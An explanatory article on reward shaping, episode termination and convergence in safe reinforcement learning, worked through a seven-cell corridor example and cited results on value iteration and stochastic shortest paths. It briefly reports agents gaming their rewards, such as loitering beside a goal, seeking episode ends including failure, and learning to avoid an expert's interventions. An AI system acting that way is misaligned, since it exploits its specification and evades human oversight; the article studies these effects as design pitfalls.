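# Reward shaping and episode termination in safe reinforcement learning

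## Goals, safe sets and what convergence means

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers have applied it to robots, self-driving cars and drug dosing, where one bad action can break a machine or injure a person. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of agents that must do their task while avoiding dangerous states.

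Before learning starts, the designer chooses the reward and the rule for ending an attempt. The designer may add small rewards or costs along the way to guide the agent towards its goal, which is called reward shaping. An attempt may end when the agent reaches the goal, fails, breaks a safety limit or runs out of time. Both choices change what the agent learns, though not always as the designer intended.

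### A corridor with a drop at one end

At each step the agent is in some state, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one attempt, from a starting state until something ends it. The usual formal model, the Markov decision process, consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward is multiplied by γ for each step it lies in the future.

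In this example, an agent moves along a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6. Cell 0 is a drop and counts as failure, cell 6 is the goal, and entering either one ends the episode. Cell 1 is a slope, where every action carries the agent down to cell 0. In cells 2 to 5, the agent may go left, go right or stay. Each action gives a reward of −1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

The value function gives the total discounted reward expected from each state under a given policy, or under the best one. Under the policy "always go right", the value of cell 5 is −1 because the agent reaches the goal in one action. From cell 4, the agent receives a reward of −1 and moves to cell 5, so the value is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. The same calculation gives −2.71 for cell 3 and −3.439 for cell 2.

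The Bellman equation is this recursion in general form. For the best policy it reads

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ],

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state that follows. If chance decides the next state, an average over the possible successors takes the place of V(s′).

Value iteration turns the equation into a procedure. Start from any guess, recompute each state's value from its successors' values, and repeat; one pass over all states is a sweep. Suppose the guess is 0 everywhere. After two sweeps cells 3 and 4 stand at −1.9 and cell 5 at −1. The third update of cell 4 then compares three numbers:

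- left: −1 + 0.9 × (−1.9) = −2.71
- stay: −1 + 0.9 × (−1.9) = −2.71
- right: −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9

The largest value is −1.9, so cell 4 keeps it, and the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated value, moves right.

At cell 2, by contrast, the best policy is to fall into the drop if the rewards consist only of step costs. Cell 1 is worth only −1, because the agent slides into the drop from there and the costs stop. Going left from cell 2 is therefore worth −1.9, while walking to the goal is worth −3.439. The rewards don't yet mark the drop as bad, which would require a penalty for failure.

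### Two ways for an episode to stop

The low penalty for falling comes from a convention for handling the end of an episode. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning tasks that distinguishes termination from truncation. Termination means that the task itself ends because of the state the agent has reached. No reward can follow, so the next state's value is zero. Truncation means that something outside the task, usually a time limit, cuts the episode off. The task would have continued, so later reward still counts and the learning algorithm should use its estimate of the next state's value. Updating one value from an estimate of the next is called bootstrapping.

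Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent loses nothing by crossing the line in a car about to crash, because the episode ends before the crash. If the finish is a truncation, the agent has reason to drive as though the race continued, which is slower and safer. In the corridor, if time runs out as the agent enters cell 3, the update should keep the value −2.71. Replacing it with 0 gets wrong what *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the most consequential implementation detail.

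### Where the agent can still be saved

The failure set contains the states the agent must never enter, here only cell 0. Forbidding only the last step into it does not make an agent safe, because the agent could still walk from cell 2 to cell 1, where no permitted action remains. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) handles such states with the viability kernel, the set of all states from which the agent can still avoid failure forever. In the corridor, the kernel is cells 2 to 6. Cell 6 belongs because the episode ends there and nothing can happen afterwards.

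A safe set is a set of states in which some policy can keep the agent forever without failure. The viability kernel is the largest safe set, but cell 3 alone is also one, since the agent can stay there. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) expresses the same requirement as forward invariance, meaning that every trajectory that starts in the set remains in it. None of these definitions involves reward, so shaping can change whether the agent leaves the kernel but not which states belong to it.

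Staying in cell 3 forever is safe but useless, with a discounted cost of 10, because the agent also has to reach a goal. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a reach-avoid problem as one that requires the agent to reach a target set without first entering the failure set. The agent does not have to stay in the target set, which can make a large difference. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a point mass that a bounded force pushes along a line. The goal is position 1, at any speed. One controller that minimises the time of first arrival overshoots the goal, turns round and passes through it again, repeating this forever, while a controller that minimises the long-run distance to the goal settles there.

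Reaching a goal and reaching it to stay give similar results when the goal consists only of equilibrium points, states in which the system can rest. Otherwise, staying is harder. The states from which an agent can safely reach a target include all those from which it can also stay there. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems* (2024), a policy that has learned only to reach the target cannot do the staying task. The corridor example avoids this difference by ending the episode at cell 6, so nothing after arrival counts.

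### What safe reinforcement learning asks for

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines the aim as maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints both during training and in deployment. An agent can satisfy the constraints in deployment after violating them in training. Without a map of the corridor, it learns that cell 1 is hopeless by sliding down it, perhaps many times, yet its final policy may be faultless. These falls use a little computing time in a simulator, but they can destroy a real robot. Many theoretical results address only the final policy. For example, Massiani and colleagues state that their results concern the optimal controller and not safe learning.

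The usual formal statement is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function c and a budget d to the ordinary model. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward among those whose expected discounted cost is at most d. Suppose c is 1 for the action that enters cell 0, the drop, and 0 otherwise. An agent that starts in cell 2 and goes left falls on its second action, at a discounted cost of 0.9. With a budget of 0, it must walk to the goal, for a discounted reward of −3.439. With a budget of 0.09, the best policy goes left from cell 2 one time in ten, which uses the whole budget and raises the expected discounted reward to about −3.285 because falling takes fewer steps than walking to the goal.

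An expected-cost budget above zero permits some failures, and the best policy may have to randomise to use up the budget exactly. Some limits, such as the torque a motor can bear or the minimum distance between two cars, must instead hold at every step. Engineers often enforce them with a safety filter, which replaces an unsafe action with a safe one before it is carried out. For a failure set, a budget of exactly zero also requires the constraint to hold at every step, since the expected discounted cost is zero only if the agent never fails.

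Many algorithms for constrained problems give the cost c a weight λ and train on the reward r − λc. They raise λ while the policy's cost exceeds its budget and lower it when the cost is below the budget. This turns the budget into a penalty for failure whose size the algorithm finds during training.

### Four meanings of "converges"

Authors in this field write that a method converges and may mean any of four things:

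- The value estimates settle: another sweep barely changes them.
- The policy becomes optimal.
- The physical state, such as a robot's position or a pendulum's angle, approaches the goal.
- Training succeeds run after run, whatever random seed starts it.

Convergence to an optimal policy does not guarantee safety, even in the corridor with step costs alone. After three sweeps from zero, the estimates for cells 1 to 5 are −1, −1.9, −2.71, −1.9 and −1, and a fourth sweep changes nothing. The greedy policy is optimal, but it leads an agent that starts in cell 2 into the drop.

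The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that the greedy policy is often optimal long before the values have converged. It also gives a bound for stopping early. If no value changed by more than ε in the last sweep, the greedy policy's value is within 2εγ/(1−γ) of the optimal value, which is 18ε at γ = 0.9.

Value estimates can be close to optimal while the action they favour is still suboptimal. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (2013) constructs a choice between a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and an alternative with a slightly lower value. Starting from zero, value iteration picks the alternative until its estimate for the first state exceeds the alternative's value. A small enough gap between the two can delay the right choice for any number of sweeps. At γ = 0.9, a gap of about 0.0004 takes 95 sweeps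 to resolve, but the wrong action loses only that 0.0004. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020) makes the general point that the difficulty disappears if a nearly optimal policy is enough.

A policy that is optimal for a discounted cost may not bring the state to the goal. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) studies linear systems in which the cost grows with the square of the distance from the goal. In its two-dimensional example, the optimal controller brings the state to the goal when the discount factor γ is below 0.02 or above 0.12, but leaves the system unstable for values in between. Each step multiplies future costs by γ, so the total cost stays finite as long as the state grows by a factor of less than 1/√γ per step. Optimality alone does not rule out growth below this limit, which is about 3.2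 at γ = 0.1 and 1.05 at γ = 0.9. For systems of this kind, the optimal controller is certain to give stability when γ is close enough to 1.

Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues (2026), in *Value iteration with stopping criterion*, study how the rule for stopping value iteration affects where the final policy takes the physical state. Their results cover deterministic systems that some policy can steer to the goal at bounded cost, provided the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. If iteration stops when the value estimates change by less than a fixed threshold between sweeps, the final policy brings the state near the goal, and a smaller threshold brings it nearer. If the threshold instead shrinks towards zero as the state nears the goal, the policy can bring the state all the way there. The proofs assume that every sweep is exact, which is rarely true when a neural network stores the values.

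In problems with continuous states, value estimates can also converge to an exact solution of the Bellman equation whose policy drives the state away from the goal. The equation has a single solution when there are finitely many states. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) proves that for linear systems with n state variables it has at least "2n choose n" solutions, which is 6 for two variables and 184,756 for ten. At most one of them yields a stable system, and the paper shows value-based learning converging to an unstable one.

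In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, Dash (2026) trained agents to reach any cell of an open 8-by-8 grid, with a reward only on arrival. Across twenty runs that differed only in the random seed, the share of start and goal pairs that the final policy solved ranged from 26% to 67%. Dash then followed each policy from every cell and found that the failures ended either in a cell where the agent stays put or in a loop. In the corridor, a policy that goes right in cell 4 and left in cell 5 would create the same kind of loop, so the agent would never fall but would also never reach the goal.

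Larger tasks show the same spread, which the usual statistics can hide. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran two standard algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the runs of PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm) failed, but the band of one standard deviation around the mean did not include the cluster of failed runs. A standard error hides even more, because it shrinks with more runs while the spread does not. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The low end of that range matters most where failure is dangerous.

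Improving one kind of convergence can worsen another. Each sweep of value iteration multiplies the largest error in the values by at most the discount factor γ, so the estimates converge quickly when γ is low. At γ = 0.1, each sweep reduces that error at least tenfold. But the optimal controller of de Brusse and colleagues is unstable over a range of discount factors that includes 0.1.

Ending episodes can also make an agent sacrifice one aim for another. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could stop the agent mid-task. When the algorithm treated each stop as a termination, the agent learned to avoid stops even with the reward for avoiding them set to zero, because each stop meant losing all later reward. Its success at the task collapsed. The opposite happens in the corridor, where each further step carries a penalty, so the agent favors ending the episode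 early.

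## Whether the episode should end at the goal

In the corridor, the episode ends when the agent enters cell 6. The designer could instead let it run on and pay the agent for staying there. Most goal-reaching tasks use one of three specifications:

- Step cost: every action costs 1, and the episode ends at the goal. *DISCOVER* (2025), a method that chooses practice goals for an agent automatically, uses this one.
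- Arrival reward: entering the goal pays 1, everything else pays 0, and the episode ends at the goal.
- Stay reward: every step that finishes in the goal pays 1, and the episode goes on. In *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026), for example, a simulated arm scores the number of steps, out of 50, that its fingertip spends very close to a target.

### When the best policies agree

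With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks right along the corridor and then, under the stay reward, remains in cell 6 collects these totals:

| Start | Step cost | Arrival reward | Stay reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 5 | −1 | 1 | 10 |
| Cell 4 | −1.9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Cell 3 | −2.71 | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| Cell 2 | −3.439 | 0.729 | 7.29 |

If the agent reaches the goal after T actions, the step costs add up to −(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), the arrival reward is worth γ^(T−1), and the stay reward is worth γ^(T−1)/(1 − γ). All three increase linearly with γ^T, so each is highest for the shortest route. When the length of a route is random, all three still favour the same policy, the one with the highest expected γ^T. *GCHR* (2025) describes this objective as maximising the discounted probability of reaching the goal.

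This agreement depends on three conditions: the discount factor is the same and below 1, only the goal ends the episode, and the agent can stay at the goal after reaching it. In the corridor, failure also ends the episode, which is why an agent with only step costs moves from cell 2 into the drop. Under the arrival reward or the stay reward, falling is worth 0 and reaching the goal is worth more, so the agent walks to the goal even without a penalty for failure.

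The specifications also rank routes differently when the agent can pass through the goal. Suppose one route reaches the goal in two actions but immediately carries the agent out for good, while another takes three actions and lets it stop there. At γ = 0.9, the fast route scores higher under the step cost (−1.9 against −2.71) and the arrival reward (0.9 against 0.81), but the slow route scores higher under the stay reward (8.1 against 0.9). In *AnyBody* (2025), a set of test tasks for robot arms, whether the episode ends at the goal depends on the task. The pushing task ends as soon as the object crosses a line, but the reaching task continues after arrival because an arm often reaches the target still moving and can't stop at once.

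Discounting matters most where a route can trap the agent, as a staircase can trap an indoor robot. Suppose each action earns a reward of −1, and a shortcut reaches the goal in one action with probability 0.8 but otherwise leaves the agent stuck forever, still receiving −1 per step. A safe route takes four actions. At γ = 0.9 the shortcut is worth −2.8 and the safe route −3.439, so the agent takes the shortcut. The arrival and stay rewards rank the routes the same way. Without discounting, even a small chance of endless penalties makes the shortcut's expected return negative infinity, so the agent takes the safe route.

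*The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) shows that, in general, if any plan is certain to reach the goal, the best plan under undiscounted step costs is too. With discounting, neither step costs nor a reward for arrival guarantees this. *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) explains why. An agent that maximises the average of γ^T, where γ is the discount factor and T is the number of steps to the goal, gains more from arriving a few steps early than it loses from arriving equally late, so it seeks risk.

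A higher discount factor makes the agent more cautious. In the example, it takes the safe route once γ exceeds about 0.93, but if the chance of getting stuck were smaller, γ would have to be closer to 1. An undiscounted arrival reward also avoids the trap, because its best value is the probability of reaching the goal, as *A Value Function Space Approach for Hierarchical Planning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2024) proves. But then a 400-step route is worth as much as a four-step one. Without a discount, value iteration also needs further conditions to guarantee a unique solution.

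### How long the values take to settle

Under the stay reward, the goal's value is 1 plus γ times itself, which gives 10 at γ = 0.9. Value iteration that starts from zero estimates it as 1, then 1.9, then 2.71. After k sweeps the estimate is (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ), which is too low by a fraction γ^k of the true value. Getting within 1% takes 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. Every other cell's value depends on the goal's, so it can't converge until the goal's value does.

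If the episode ends at the goal, the goal's value is zero, so an initial guess of zero is exact and needs no sweeps to converge. Under the arrival reward, the value of cell 5 is exact after one sweep, cell 4 after two, cell 3 after three and cell 2 after four.

The greedy policy can be correct before the values are exact. After three sweeps under the stay reward, the goal's estimate is only 2.71 out of 10, but the estimates already increase towards the goal, and the greedy action is correct in cells 2 to 5. The arrival reward also needs three sweeps to make those actions correct, so in the corridor, termination makes the values exact sooner but does not improve the policy any sooner.

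Slow convergence of the value estimates does more harm when the agent must choose between the goal and something clearly worse. A one-off reward worth half as much as the goal has the higher estimated value for the first six sweeps at γ = 0.9 and the first 68 at γ = 0.99. If the agent can stay in the goal, the designer can avoid this by ending the episode there with a single reward of 1/(1 − γ), the full value of staying.

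### Loitering beside the goal

The reward for reaching the goal has to be large if the agent also receives a reward for every step before it gets there. Designers often give a living reward, a constant positive reward for each step the episode continues, to teach a robot not to fall over. With a living reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, staying alive forever gives a discounted return of 10.

Suppose the action that enters the goal gives a bonus of 5 in place of the living reward, and the episode then ends. From cell 5, entering at once is worth 5, waiting one step first is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and never entering is worth 10, so the agent stays beside the goal. For entering to be better than staying out, the bonus must exceed 10, whichever cell the agent starts from. At γ = 0.99 it must exceed 100, and without discounting no finite bonus is enough. Koenig points out that if the agent can repeat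 a loop with a positive total reward, its best strategy is to put off the goal indefinitely.

Per-step penalties produce the opposite error, and both errors arise because the value after termination is set to zero. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) argues that this zero is not neutral. It is less than the agent could earn by continuing when every reward is positive, but more when every reward is negative. In the negative case, the agent therefore seeks out any state that ends the episode, even a failure.

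### The same bias in imitation learning

A designer can introduce this bias without choosing any living reward or step cost. In imitation learning, the agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. One common method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's actions from the agent's and rewards the agent for actions it classifies as the expert's. If D is the classifier's estimated probability that an action came from the expert, a popular reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative.

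Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, illustrate the problem using two states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent moves from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 and then to the goal. The best possible classifier gives D = 1/2 for the move from state 1 to state 2, D = 2/3 for the move into the goal, and D = 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. The rewards, −log₁₀(1 − D), are about 0.30, 0.48 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.77 and the detour earns 1.06, because the agent collects the 0.30 twice.

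On tasks that require survival, this bias can look like successful imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that receives a bonus for each step it survives. They used an untrained classifier with D fixed at 0.5, so every step gave the same positive reward. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score and beat an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. On tasks where a robot arm had to finish in as few steps as possible, the same reward formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

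Another common formula, log D, is never positive and so encourages the agent to end the episode quickly. *SQIL* (2019) notes that this happens to suit the game Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land and landing ends the episode.

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to add an absorbing state, which the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. The classifier learns a reward for this state as it does for any other. With this change, and an algorithm that reuses old data, the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that an episode may end in several ways, only some of which are successes. Since every ending leads to the same absorbing state, the reward learned there can't distinguish success from failure, which matters for safety.

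### Finding the goal for the first time

An agent learns nothing from an arrival reward until it first reaches the goal. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for agents that have no model of their environment, keeps an estimate of each action's value in each state. After each action, it moves the estimate towards the reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. If every estimate starts at zero and only arrival is rewarded, every estimate stays at zero until the first arrival. Until then, the agent has no record of what it has tried, and at best it moves at random.

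An agent that acts at random can take exponentially long to reach the goal. On a staircase where one action climbs a step and the other sends the agent back to the bottom, a randomly acting agent needs 2,046 actions on average to climb ten steps and 2,097,150 to climb twenty.

With a step cost, the estimated value of each action the agent tries drops below zero while untried actions stay at zero, so a greedy agent turns to the untried ones. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved that a step cost makes the search tractable. In a deterministic task with n states, the number of actions the agent needs to first reach the goal grows no faster than n³.

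In *Exploration with and without a Map* (1993), Koenig and Simmons proved that no algorithm that starts without a map has a worst-case growth rate better than cubic in the number of states. They constructed a task with n states on which any such algorithm may need (n³ − n)/6 actions, or 1,540 for 21 states. Building a map along the way can still help on particular tasks. In another of their examples, with 101 states, Q-learning can need 62,475 actions, while a version that plans with a map needs at most 3,974.

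Koenig shows that an arrival reward works just as well as negative rewards if the initial estimates are 1 instead of 0. He converts one set of estimates into the other and finds that the agent chooses the same action at every step, given the same tie-breaking. Both successful set-ups start with optimistic estimates, which are at least as high as each action's true value and which experience can only lower.

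Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, compared step costs with an arrival reward on a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95, and the step costs again led to faster learning. They relate the result to the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. The smallest gap on the chain was 0.0485 with step costs and 0.0024 with an arrival reward. The ratio of 20 is 1/(1 − γ), so an arrival reward of 20 would make the two gaps equal. But it would not speed up a Q-learning agent that starts with estimates of zero and picks the action with the highest estimate, because multiplying every reward by 20 leaves the order of the estimates unchanged. Koenig and Simmons's account, based on the initial estimates, explains the result better.

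The proof assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, which is awkward for safe learning because it rules out drops and traps. In the corridor, an optimistic agent would try going left from cell 2 because it had not done so before. The analysis also covers only deterministic tasks in which the agent stores a separate number for each state and action.

### Three versions of a reaching task

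Most robots have continuous states and use neural networks, so these theorems don't apply to them directly. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, compared goal specifications on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that must bring its fingertip to a target. They trained agents on three versions:

- Guiding reward: minus the distance to the target while outside it and 1 for each step inside, for a fixed 1,000 steps.
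- Contact reward: 1 for each step inside the target and 0 elsewhere, also for 1,000 steps. This is the stay reward.
- Minimum time: −1 per step, until the fingertip reaches the target with near-zero velocity and the episode ends.

In the minimum-time version, running out of time does not end the episode. The arm moves to a new starting position, the target stays where it is, and the penalties continue to add up, including one for the reset. The agent therefore can't avoid the step penalties by timing out. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an agent that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps scores −385.

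Vasan and colleagues ran the soft actor-critic algorithm 30 times on each version, with both a large and a small target. Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward and somewhat more slowly with the contact reward. Minimum-time agents learned more slowly still, and their results varied more during training.

The ranking changed when Vasan and colleagues tested the final policies over 500 episodes of 5,000 steps each. The minimum-time policies reached the large target about three times as fast as the others and the small target about twice as fast. They also stayed on target longer, earning more than 500 extra points at 1 point per step. Even when scored by the guiding reward, they matched the agents trained with it on the large target and beat them on the small one.

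The near-zero velocity condition complicates the comparison because it makes part of "remain" a requirement for reaching the goal. If the episode had ended at the first touch, the agent would have had no reason to slow down, like the agent that passes through its goal in two actions. The contact reward also favours stopping, but only because an agent that drifts out again loses reward. When Vasan and colleagues scored all the policies on the minimum-time task, the other two groups did poorly, largely because they struggled to slow down enough. The experiment therefore supports combining step costs with a goal that requires the agent to nearly stop, and is weaker evidence for step costs alone.

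### The time limit and the initial policy

Vasan and colleagues next asked when minimum-time learning succeeds at all. For each of several time limits, they ran an untrained policy, which draws random actions from a bell curve, for 20,000 steps and counted how often it hit the target. They did this on Reacher and on a task in which the agent swings a ball into a cup. The number of hits changed substantially with the limit. A short limit can reset the agent before it reaches the target, and a long one can leave it stuck in uninformative states.

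They then trained agents under each limit, with 30 runs per limit, and found that the limits with more initial hits led to better learning. They conclude that the time limit is a setting for the designer to tune rather than part of the task. In their version, the designer can change it freely because a timeout leaves the goal and the accumulated cost unchanged.

They suggest a rule of thumb of at least 10 hits in 20,000 steps. The algorithm learns from batches of 256 steps drawn from the last 100,000, so at that rate about one batch in eight contains a hit. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026), a mathematical study of a target-pursuit task, also attributes slow learning to where rewards are found rather than how rarely they come.

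The rule worked on four real robots, two arms and two small mobile robots, which learned from camera images. The Franka arm averaged 12.6 initial hits with a 3-second limit, 13.0 with a 6-second limit and 7.8 with a 30-second limit. With suitable limits, the four robots learned their tasks in about 1.1 to 4.4 hours of movement each, not counting resets and charging, over five runs per task.

The robot experiments also partly test the role of the velocity condition, because their episodes ended when the target filled a set share of the camera image (1.5% for one arm), whatever the arm's speed. On the two arms, the minimum-time policies were only marginally faster than policies trained with a guiding reward, but they stayed on target longer. The velocity condition therefore can't fully explain the longer stay, although the guiding reward on the robots also differed from the one in simulation.

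Later work supports the claim that learning is slower more clearly than the claim that the final policy is better. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learns to turn a crystal to a target orientation. It learned more slowly with a penalty of 1 per step and a final reward of 100 than with a dense reward that also scored each movement and gave the same 100 at the end. After training, the agent performed equally well with either reward, over five runs each. The task and the dense reward both differ from those in Reacher, so the result doesn't refute Vasan and colleagues, but it suggests that their gain in final performance depends on the task or on the guiding reward they compared against.

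The time-limit result also has an exception. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) studies agents that return to the start at random moments, including on MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. The reset rate made little difference under a step cost, with 2,048 runs for each rate, and the most frequent resets slightly slowed learning. The paper attributes this to the cost giving the agent information on every step, so that finding the goal is no longer the hard part. This is close to Koenig and Simmons's mechanism, and it probably works here because MountainCar has few actions and only two state variables. A robot arm with continuous movements and a camera has far too many untried actions to try them all, so it still depends on hitting the target by chance early in training.

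## When value iteration finds a policy that reaches the goal

Koenig and Liu showed that undiscounted step costs favour a plan that is certain to reach the goal, if one exists. Value iteration can compute such a plan, but without a discount, whether it does depends on the costs and sometimes on the initial guess. With the wrong combination of these, it produces a policy that never reaches the goal.

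### Stochastic shortest paths

A stochastic shortest path problem is a Markov decision process with no discounting and a goal state that the agent never leaves and where every action is free. The theory minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, so a reward of −1 becomes a cost of 1. If J(s) is the expected total cost from state s, the Bellman equation reads

J(s) = min over actions a of [ c(s, a) + average of J(s′) ], with J(goal) = 0,

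where c(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s, and the average runs over the possible next states s′.

A policy is proper if it is certain to reach the goal eventually, whatever the starting state. Equivalently, there is some number m such that the policy has a positive chance of reaching the goal within m steps from every state (Hansen, 2012, *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*). If that chance is at least 10% from every state, the chance of not having reached the goal after k blocks of m steps is at most 0.9^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

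In 1991 Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis analysed problems with finitely many states and actions under two conditions:

- At least one proper policy exists.
- Every improper policy has infinite expected cost from at least one state.

They proved that under these two conditions the best policy is proper, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, and value iteration converges to it from any initial guess. The second condition holds automatically if every step outside the goal has a positive cost, because an agent that never arrives then accumulates cost without limit. Current work, including Xu, Wei and Chen's *OPSRL-SSP* (2026), still starts from the same two conditions.

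In this theory, "goal" means any state that ends the episode, including an unsafe one. If falling into the drop ends the episode in the corridor, a policy that always falls from cell 2 counts as proper. If the agent instead stays in the drop and keeps incurring a cost of 1 per step, no policy is proper, because none can reach cell 6 from cell 0 or cell 1. Value iteration starting from zero then raises the costs of cells 0 and 1 by 1 per sweep without end, but the costs of cells 2 to 5 still converge to the correct values of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

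### Why the two conditions give one solution

Suppose J solves the equation and the agent follows the greedy policy for J. Applying the equation k times shows that J(s) equals the expected cost of the first k steps from s plus the expected value of J at the state the agent reaches after those steps.

For every k, J equals the expected cost of the greedy policy's first k steps plus the average of J over the states the agent may then be in. If the greedy policy were improper, the first term would grow without limit from some state. The second term is bounded because J is a fixed list of finite numbers, so the sum could not stay equal to J. The greedy policy must therefore be proper. As k grows, the probability that the agent has reached the goal approaches one. J is zero at the goal, so the second term vanishes, and J is exactly the cost of the greedy policy.

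No other proper policy has a lower expected cost. The equation takes a minimum over actions, so J(s) is at most the expected cost of k steps under any policy plus the expected value of J at the state reached after those steps. For every proper policy, that second term goes to zero as k grows. Any solution must therefore equal the lowest expected cost among proper policies, so the equation has only one solution.

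### A free place to wait

The argument fails if an improper policy has zero cost. *Value and Policy Iteration in Optimal Control and Adaptive Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2015) gives an example with one state besides the goal, where the agent can either wait at cost 0 or move to the goal at cost 1. Every number from 0 to 1 satisfies the Bellman equation, J = min(J, 1).

If value iteration starts with an estimate of 0.4, the estimate stays there, and the greedy policy waits forever because moving costs more, at 1. If the estimate starts at 5, it drops to 1 in one sweep and stays there. This is the correct cost of reaching the goal, but waiting and moving tie at 1, so whether the agent ever moves depends on the tie-breaking rule.

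Policy iteration, which alternates between computing the exact cost of a policy and switching to the greedy actions, has the opposite problem. If it starts with the policy that moves, it computes a cost of 1, at which moving and waiting tie, and may stop there even though the policy that waits has a cost of 0. This error helps a designer who wants the agent to reach the goal.

A reward for reaching the goal creates the same tie if there is no discount. In a state next to the goal, the agent can enter the goal for a reward of 1, or wait for a reward of 0 and enter later. The state's value V therefore satisfies V = max(V, 1). Every V of 1 or more solves this equation, so value iteration never corrects an initial guess that is too high.

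Bertsekas proves that for deterministic problems with non-negative costs, including those with infinitely many states, the solution is unique among non-negative functions that are zero at the goal if two conditions hold. First, the lowest possible cost must be positive everywhere outside the goal. Second, wherever that cost is finite, policies that finish in finite time must be able to get arbitrarily close to that cost. The free waiting place violates the first condition.

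If the agent has infinitely many actions, value iteration from zero may not converge to the true cost, even when the solution is unique. In another of Bertsekas's examples, the state is a number x ≥ 0. The agent can stop at a cost of 1, or increase x by any positive amount at a cost of x. Stopping at once is best everywhere, so the true cost is 1. But after k sweeps from zero, the estimate is the smaller of 1 and kx. At x = 0.001 it takes 1,000 sweeps to reach 1, and at x = 0 it stays at 0 forever, because the agent can plan k steps so small that their total cost is close to 0. This cannot happen if the agent has finitely many actions.

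### A system that does best by doing nothing

In *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming*, Bertsekas (2017) finds two solutions in a simple control problem. The state is a number x, the goal is 0, and the controller chooses a push u. With a growth factor of 2, the next state is 2x + u and each step costs u². Only pushing has a cost, so the cheapest policy is u = 0, which doubles x at every step.

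Suppose the current estimate of the total cost is Px². The next sweep picks u to minimise

u² + P(2x + u)².

The best push is u = −2Px/(P + 1), and substituting it gives a new estimate with 4P/(P + 1) in place of P. Successive values of P are 1, 2, 2.667 and 2.909, and they approach 3. At P = 3 the push is −1.5x, so x halves at every step. The total cost of 3x² is the lowest any stable linear policy can achieve.

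If value iteration starts from P = 0, however, it stays there, because 0 is also a solution. Any positive start leads to 3. The greedy push based on an estimate P turns x into 2x/(P + 1), which shrinks x only if P is above 1. Starting from 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.36 and then 1.07, so two sweeps are enough for a stable policy. Starting from 0.001 takes six sweeps. Zero is a common default and the only non-negative start that fails here, although it was the best initial guess for the goal state in the corridor.

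If policy iteration starts from a stable linear policy, it converges to the best stable policy, with P = 3, rather than to the lower-cost policy of doing nothing.

### Adding a small cost away from the goal

The usual remedy is to add a small cost δ to every step outside the goal, solve the new problem, and let δ shrink. Bertsekas (2017) analyses this method for non-negative costs in *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*. He calls a policy proper at a state if its cost and expected number of steps to the goal from that state are both finite. With the extra cost, a policy whose expected number of steps is infinite has infinite cost, so it can't be optimal at any state where a proper policy exists.

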